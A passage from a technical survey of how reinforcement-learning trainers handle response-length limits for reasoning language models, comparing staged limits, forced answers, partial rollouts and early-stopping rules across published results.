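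The 14-billion-parameter model started out more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter model, and the team feared that a 24K-token limit would reduce its accuracy, so they started at 28K and went straight to 40K. Training on mathematics raised the smaller model's score on AIME 2025 from 75.2% to 81.9% and the larger model's from 82.3% to 83.3%. The team didn't run a comparison with a fixed limit, so these results don't show whether the schedule caused the gains.

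### Growing into the limit

The initial limit can also be high enough for the model's usual responses and be raised only when responses begin to need more room. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a model whose architecture lets it generate long responses with unusually little compute. Its developers first trained it with a limit of 40K tokens, then raised the limit to 48K, 56K, 64K, 72K and 80K.

They decided when to move to the next stage by checking whether perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the generated text is to the model, had settled and whether the 99th percentile of response length was approaching the limit. At that point, only about one response in a hundred is close to being cut off. This schedule tries to raise the limit before the model's responses outgrow it. *Nemotron-Cascade* has a similar-looking schedule, but its compression stage makes the model fit a limit that is too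 small for it and still truncates about 15% of responses after 100 steps.

Training nevertheless became unstable late in each stage. The developers traced this to wrong responses, which grew much faster than right ones and often reached the limit first. Song and colleagues saw a similar difference in their small model, whose wrong responses averaged about 52,600 characters before training, compared with about 21,900 for right ones. When the loss is averaged over tokens, longer wrong responses have more weight than their share of the responses, and a higher limit lets that weight increase.

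The developers also had to change the training data. They used the 40K model to select suitable problems for the longer stages, and they cut back on synthetic reasoning data, which had destabilised training at these lengths.

### Lowering the limit again

Song and colleagues doubted that the limit should only go up. In DeepScaleR's training logs, they found problems at both ends of its schedule. With the 8K limit, about 42% of responses were initially truncated, and with the 24K limit, the model's entropy collapsed.

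Many of the truncated responses were to hard problems, and others were to problems with many conditions, which the model checked repeatedly. Both kinds of problem tend to have long prompts, so Song and colleagues split the training data by prompt length. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation on short prompts with an 8K limit, on the full set at 16K, and on long prompts at 24K. Matching problems to the limit reduces truncation without raising the limit or masking truncated responses.

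They then tried several limits for a fourth stage on the full set. After choosing 16K, they tried several more for a fifth stage. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Limit | Fourth stage | Fifth stage |
|---|---|---|
| 8K | – | 53.5% |
| 16K | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| 24K | 56.5% | 55.6% |
| 32K | 56.6% | – |

The 16K limit worked best both times. Song and colleagues explain that the model had explored harder problems in the longer stages but had also picked up repetitive habits, which a tighter limit could remove. The model's responses in the third stage averaged only 6,000 to 7,000 tokens, so going back to 16K would cut off few useful attempts.

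However, the evidence that 16K is the best limit is weak. It leads by only about 1 point, based on single runs, and every version of the fifth stage scored lower than the fourth stage it started from. Changes to other settings had a larger effect. When Song and colleagues removed the KL penalty and almost all of the entropy bonus (a reward for keeping the model's choices varied), a fifth stage at 16K reached 60.0%. A longer run with neither term reached 61.6%.

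Their stronger argument is that low limits reduce the variety of the model's responses, measured by entropy. In separate runs, entropy quickly fell to a low value with limits of 4K, 8K and 12K, but settled at a stable level with 16K, 20K and 24K. A model that loses its variety in the first stage would have few different responses to learn from when the limit rises.

But a low limit doesn't always have this effect, and it is at most one of several causes of entropy collapse. Chen and colleagues saw entropy collapse within about 100 steps when they made two or four updates from each batch of responses. It did not collapse with one update per batch, the setting they used from the 8K stage onward. He and colleagues prevented collapse at 8K by raising the weight of an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below a target. The collapse in DeepScaleR's logs came at 24K, where the runs by Song and colleagues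 were stable.

The resulting model, FASTCURL-1.5B-Preview, matched DeepScaleR's 43.1% on AIME 2024 after about 860 steps, roughly half as many as DeepScaleR took. Its wrong responses were 32% shorter than the starting model's, and its correct ones were 13% shorter. A trainer would want this kind of shortening, though the new selection of problems may have contributed as much as the limits. Song and colleagues tested only the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

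### When a short first stage does lasting harm

*GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on a family of open models, gives the clearest result against staging. It compares a staged run with one that used a 64K limit from the start. In the staged run, responses became shorter and accuracy dropped early on. The final 64K stage did not make up for the drop, which the report calls irreversible. The run that used 64K throughout kept improving and ended with higher accuracy.

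The developers explain that supervised fine-tuning had already taught the model to write responses of up to 64K tokens, and that the stages with shorter limits made it unlearn this. They ran the comparison on a smaller experimental model, not GLM-4.5 itself. Training at 64K from the start also takes more compute per step, so their result doesn't establish which approach gives the best accuracy for a given amount of compute, only which reaches the best final accuracy.

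Raising the limit can fail to restore long reasoning that a model lost under a shorter limit, because reinforcement learning reinforces only behavior that still appears in the model's responses. Suppose a model needs very long reasoning to solve certain problems and attempts it in 10% of its responses. A group of 16 responses then has an 81% chance of containing at least one attempt. If a training stage with a short limit has reduced the rate to 0.1%, the chance is only 1.6%, so training with the higher limit has very few attempts to reinforce.

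This mechanism should do more harm to models that depend on long reasoning, and the published results roughly fit that pattern.

| Starting model | First limit | Accuracy in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| R1 distillation, 1.5B (Luo and colleagues) | 8K | Rose |
| R1 distillation, 7B (He and colleagues) | 8K | About the same at the end |
| R1 distillation, 7B (Chen and colleagues) | 8K | Fell, then recovered |
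| Qwen3-8B (*Correct, Concise and Complete*) | 8K | Fell by 6.6 points on AIME 2025 |
| Small GLM model | Below 64K | Fell and did not recover |

The R1 distillations seem to have written much unnecessary text. The model trained by He and colleagues lost more than half of its average response length on AIME 2024 without losing accuracy. Shortening the responses of such a model does little harm, and the later growth in length starts from more efficient responses. Qwen3-8B had less unnecessary text to cut, although its run lasted only 50 steps and had no later stage in which it could recover.

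In *POLARIS*, An, Xie and colleagues similarly warn that reducing the limit in the first stage carries risks, and they recommend starting with the maximum length suggested by the model's developers whenever resources allow. When they applied DeepScaleR's recipe to Qwen3 models, accuracy improved only slightly or even declined. This result doesn't show that the reduced limit was the cause, however. They attribute much of the problem to DeepScaleR's training set, which was too easy for stronger models. On the same data, a 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation soon earned an average reward above 0.7 and learned little more.

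An and colleagues still raised the limit in stages for Polaris-4B-Preview, which started from Qwen3-4B, using limits of 40K, 48K and 52K over 700 steps. Training took 10 days on 32 H800 GPUs, or about 7,700 GPU-hours, twice as many as DeepScaleR used on an older type of GPU. Starting at 40K avoids most of the risk of a short first stage, but it also loses most of the compute savings.

### Limits that few responses reach

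Raising the limit allows longer responses, but training may still include few of them. In the Polaris run, fewer than 10% of responses reached the 52K limit. An and colleagues tested the trained model on 60 AIME problems, with 32 responses to each. Only 26% of the responses longer than 32K tokens, the model's pretraining context length, were correct.

Some of this is to be expected, since hard problems produce both long responses and wrong answers. But An and colleagues also found that the model was handling long texts badly. They applied YaRN, a method that rescales how a model encodes token positions so that it can work with longer texts than it was trained on. Accuracy on these long responses rose from 26% to over 50% without further training. With YaRN, the model also kept improving as the evaluation limit rose towards 96K, while without it the gains nearly stopped after 64K.

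For this model, a change at test time achieved what training with a 52K limit had not. An and colleagues recommend it for the late stages of training, when raising the limit further would require too much compute. *Nemotron-Cascade* combined the two approaches. Its model was tested at 64K with YaRN, but left part of that budget unused until the 40K stage trained it to write longer responses.

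## Forcing an answer or resuming later instead of cutting off

With penalties, masks and staged limits, the trainer still has to handle unfinished responses. Forcing an answer, resuming a response later or stopping it early changes how the response ends, which also changes what the reward measures.

### Making the model answer

Reasoning models usually write their reasoning between two markers and then give a solution. With forced interruption, when the reasoning reaches a set length, the software inserts a short sentence and the closing marker, and the model continues from there so that the verifier has an answer to check.

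*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* uses interruptions in its recipe, ScaleRL. Most of its runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model with about 12,000 tokens for reasoning and 2,000 for the solution. The software interrupts the reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens by inserting the words "Okay, time is up. Let me stop thinking and formulate a final answer now." The point varies so that the model learns to answer after different amounts of reasoning.

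Let p now be the chance that the model closes its reasoning before the interruption, a the accuracy of those responses, and q the accuracy of forced answers. If every interrupted response reaches an answer,

J = p · a + (1 − p) · q,

∇J = (a − q) · ∇p + p · ∇a + (1 − p) · ∇q.

When truncation counts as failure, the push to finish is a · ∇p. Forcing an answer reduces it to (a − q) · ∇p, where q is the accuracy of forced answers, and adds a term that trains the model to answer well from incomplete reasoning. In the earlier example of eight responses, if one of the three unfinished responses gives a right answer when forced, q is 1/3 and the push falls from 0.60 to 0.27. If forced answers were as accurate as the others, the push would be zero, and the policy could use its whole budget on every problem without losing reward.

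A forced answer can also be a lucky guess. This rarely matters on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but a blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time. When the guess is right, GRPO reinforces all the reasoning before it, including any repetitive loop.

The soft length penalty didn't improve on interruptions, but it wasn't clearly worse either. The study fits a curve to each run's accuracy on held-out problems to estimate the ceiling that accuracy is approaching. The estimated ceilings for the two methods differed by no more than the study's error margin of 0.02.

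Interruption doesn't guarantee a finished response, because the model can overrun the space left for its solution. The study's baseline also used interruptions, but its truncation ratio rose above 10% and training became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. The study drops truncated responses from the batch, so a high ratio leaves fewer responses to learn from. With 768 responses per batch, ratios of 10% to 15% typically coincided with a drop in performance that did not recover on its own. The full ScaleRL recipe kept the ratio below 5% for more than 90% of training. For a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, the ratio stayed below 2%, perhaps because that model follows the inserted instruction more reliably. These are correlations, and truncation may rise because a policy that is already deteriorating writes longer responses.

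The size of the budget mattered more than the choice between interruption and penalty. Raising it from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens lifted the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. But the 32,000-token run needed about 11,300 GPU-hours to make half its total gain, compared with about 2,500 for the 14,000-token run.

### Which tokens to train on

The policy did not choose the inserted sentence, so the trainer should leave it out of the loss. The probability of an interrupted response is

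π(reasoning) · 1 · π(answer, given the reasoning and the inserted sentence).

The inserted sentence contributes a factor of 1 to the response's probability whatever the weights are, so it adds nothing to the gradient. The policy sampled the reasoning before the sentence and the answer after it, so both belong in the loss. If the trainer also included the inserted tokens, rewarding a right answer would train the model to write "time is up" by itself, and penalizing a wrong one would make it less likely to close its reasoning, even though it did not generate the closing sentence.

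The loss should also include the answer's EOS token. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) shows that responses can become longer and be truncated more often when training omits most endings. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token. One method, Early Stopping Rollout, does this only for the first 100 tokens, so the student never trains on the ending of a longer response. After 250 steps, the student's responses averaged about 20,000 tokens in testing, and 57% were truncated. With training on complete responses, they averaged about 10,000 tokens, 20% were truncated, and accuracy was 6.6 points higher.

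Interruption carries a milder form of this risk. An interrupted response trains the model to end its answer but not its reasoning. The model learns to end its reasoning only from responses where it does so unaided. If the software interrupts most responses during training, the finished model may still depend on interruptions when people use it.

### Training only the closing marker

Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, reversed the rule and trained on the inserted marker alone. They used supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward. Their 14-billion-parameter model had been trained on reasoning of at most 16,000 tokens, yet on LiveCodeBench it filled its 40,960-token context 60% of the time.

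They let the model reason, inserted the closing marker after a fixed number of tokens, and had the model write an answer. In their first experiments, they inserted the marker after 20,000 tokens and collected 10,709 examples. One run trained on every token of these examples. Another trained only on the closing marker and the EOS token, which their software always included. A control run replaced the examples with ordinary ones. All three runs also included a sample of the earlier training data. "Overlong" in the table means the model had not closed its reasoning within 32,768 tokens.

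| Second round of training | AIME 2024, overlong | AIME 2024, score | GPQA Diamond, overlong | GPQA Diamond, score | LiveCodeBench, overlong | LiveCodeBench, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 55.0% | 18.2% | 57.4% | 60.0% | 28.6% |
| Ordinary examples | 15.1% | 56.5% | 30.0% | 52.6% | 24.2% | 46.0% |
| Every token | 34.0% | 51.3% | 49.6% | 44.3% | 39.7% | 33.6% |
| Closing marker and EOS only | 0.6% | 35.4% | 0.4% | 55.7% | 0.5% | 41.8% |

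Training on every token made the problem worse on AIME 2024, even though every example closed its reasoning at 20,000 tokens. Each example contained one closing marker and thousands of tokens of overlong reasoning, so the model mostly learned to write more overlong reasoning. Teknium and colleagues saw many loops in these examples. They suspect that phrases such as a repeated "Alternatively" make the model keep reasoning, and that the training made such phrases more common.

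Training only on the closing marker nearly eliminated overlong responses but lowered the AIME 2024 score by 19.6 points. Responses that never closed their reasoning were already unlikely to be correct, so nearly all of the lost points must come from responses that used to finish. Some of those probably needed more than 20,000 tokens. The model may also have learned to close its reasoning too early, since nothing in its training directly penalised that.

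For the released model, Teknium and colleagues moved the marker to 30,000 tokens. The overlong rate on AIME 2024 fell to 0.1% and the score was 55.4%, so the earlier loss of accuracy on that test disappeared. On AIME 2025, the score fell from 48.7% to 46.8%. LiveCodeBench rose from 28.6% to 42.5%, but that gain can't be attributed to the marker, because the control run had reached 46.0% without any training on when to stop.

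### Saving a response and resuming it

Interruption and marker training both make the model finish sooner. A partial rollout instead spreads a long response over several training steps. *Kimi k1.5* first described such a system. The system gives each response a token budget per step, and when a response exceeds the budget, it saves the unfinished text in a buffer and continues it in the next step. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, for example, a response of 20,000 tokens takes three steps and gets its reward in the third.

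The per-step budget then controls only how long the trainer waits, while the context window or a separate cap limits how long a response can become. In *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a paused response receives no reward and isn't yet eligible for training. The eventual reward depends on whether the whole response is right, as it would with a much higher limit. The per-step budget therefore doesn't push the model to be brief, and *Kimi k1.5* uses a separate length reward to do that. Because a response stuck in a repetition loop could continue for many steps, the system also detects repetition and stops those responses early.

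Later systems pause responses when enough others have finished, rather than at a fixed number of tokens. *APRIL* (2025) starts more responses than a training step needs, stops generation once it has the required number, and resumes the rest in the next step. GRPO needs all the rewards for a prompt before it can compute a baseline, so if only six of eight responses to a prompt have finished, *APRIL* keeps the six until the other two finish.

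This arrangement delays long responses. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) points out that the difficulty of the training data then drifts, because the first steps receive mainly short responses and the long ones arrive later. Its remedy is to keep responses grouped by the batch of prompts they came from and train on each batch together. In a long training run, most delayed responses eventually arrive, so the drift should matter most early on or when the trainer discards responses for being too old.

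### Tokens from an older policy

The trainer updates the weights between steps, so a resumed response contains text from several versions of the policy. In the example of 20,000 tokens, the first 8,000 come from the policy of two updates ago, the next 8,000 from the previous one, and the last 4,000 from the current one. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) calls this delay policy lag and measures it in updates.

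Lag matters because the policy gradient assumes that the current policy wrote the responses. If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.1, that token appears twice as often in the saved text as it should. The usual correction weights each token by the ratio

ρ = (probability under the current policy) / (probability under the policy that wrote it),

which is 0.5 here. For a whole response, the exact weight would be the product of all its ratios, and products of thousands of numbers are unstable. If each of 5,000 ratios were 1.001, the product would be 148. Trainers therefore usually weight tokens separately. This corrects for the choice of each token but not for how likely the current policy would have been to reach that point in the text.

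*Iris* (2026), a report on a search agent, stores each token's original probability and policy version, then applies truncated importance sampling. ("Truncated" here refers to a cap on the weight, not to the length of the response.) *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) also combines paused responses with a correction for older policies. *Kimi k1.5* allows a simpler solution, leaving older segments out of the loss. But then the model trains on only the last 4,000 tokens of a 20,000-token response, which may contain little besides final checks and the answer, while it trains on all the reasoning in a short response.

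*TeleChat to Xing4* offers an optional filter that discards responses containing text from policies that are too old. To keep groups complete, the filter discards all responses to a prompt if any one of them fails. If each response has a 5% chance of failing, a group of eight has a 34% chance of being discarded. Since the oldest responses are usually the longest, the filter would mainly remove prompts that need long reasoning.

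Mixing policy versions doesn't have to harm training. ScaleRL's generators load new weights without waiting for responses to end, then continue half-written reasoning with the updated policy. The study compared this with generating whole batches from a fixed policy and then making several updates on them. Both methods approached similar performance ceilings, but the continuous one needed less compute to get there. The researchers attribute this to its text being closer, on average, to what the current policy would write. Performance was best when the trainer could run up to eight updates ahead of the generators, and a limit of four was about as good.

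### Stopping responses that seem to have failed

Resuming a response is wasteful if it has already gone wrong. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO* (a different team from the one behind MicroCoder-GRPO), try to recognise such responses as the model writes them. At each token, they compute what they call regret:

g = log(probability of the most likely token) − log(probability of the token drawn).

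If the software draws the most likely token, g is 0. If it draws a token with a probability of 0.05 when the favourite had 0.60, g is 2.5. They rescale g by its recent mean and standard deviation and keep a running average z, in which each new token has a weight of 0.1. With V as the prediction of PPO's critic, generation stops when

z > β · max(V, 0.2).

Promising responses can therefore contain more unlikely tokens before the rule stops them. The trainer adjusts β so that about 25% of responses stop early. A stopped response gets a reward of −1, and PPO treats it as finished.

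With a weight of 0.1, the last ten tokens determine 65% of z, although Li and colleagues describe it as cumulative. The rule therefore reacts to a short burst of unlikely tokens where the critic predicts a low value, rather than to an error thousands of tokens earlier. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it misses wrong steps to which the model assigns high probability, because the regret is then near zero. It probably also misses many repetition loops, since each next token in a loop is usually very predictable.

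A response now gets the reward only if it is correct and has never triggered the stopping rule. To find out how often the rule was wrong, Li and colleagues let responses continue past the stopping point and masked the extra tokens. They report a false-positive rate of 2.7%, but describe it once as a share of correct responses and once as a share of all responses. If it is a share of all responses and a quarter of them stop early, about 11% of the stopped responses would have been correct. A fixed stopping rate also becomes harder to justify as the policy improves, because once more than 75% of responses would be correct, stopping 25% must stop some correct ones.

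They trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter R1 distillations with a limit of 8,192 tokens. For the 7B model, early stopping reduced total generated tokens by 22% compared with ordinary PPO. The table gives its accuracy on AIME 2024 and the average length of its training responses.

| Variant | AIME 2024 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 45.3% | 4,189 |
| Full method | 46.3% | 3,278 |
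| No failure penalty | 43.7% | 3,522 |
| No initial training period for the critic | 44.2% | 3,353 |
| Critic's prediction only | 44.0% | 4,258 |
| Regret only | 44.8% | 4,244 |
| Stopping at random | 42.4% | 3,342 |

The full method scored 1 point higher than PPO, a difference that chance could easily produce with 32 attempts at 30 problems. It gained 2 to 3 points on two easier benchmarks. Random stopping at the same rate scored 3.9 points lower than the full method, so where to stop seems to matter. But every partial version also scored below ordinary PPO, and the two that used only one signal saved no tokens. The evidence that the method saves compute is therefore better than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

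The method did not teach the model to write less. Li and colleagues measured how long responses would have been without early stopping, and the average closely followed that of ordinary PPO. Nearly all of the saving came from stopping responses early during training, so someone who wants shorter answers from the finished model would need another method.

*Selective Rollout* (2026) stops groups of similar attempts early, without having to judge whether any of them will fail. It trains agents that act in up to 30 steps, and at step 10 it compares the eight partial attempts at each task. If they are very similar, it stops all eight, because they will probably earn the same reward and GRPO would then learn nothing from them. This reduced generation time by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 19%). Because all eight attempts stop together, none of them needs a reward and none is favoured over the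 others.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) relies on prediction more than *ESPO* does. A separate model estimates an agent's chance of success after each action. Once the estimate is high or low enough, the software stops the attempt and uses the predicted outcome as the reward. Training could then favour attempts that the model wrongly predicts will succeed. To reduce this risk, one version lets four attempts in each group of 16 run to the end and gives them their real rewards.
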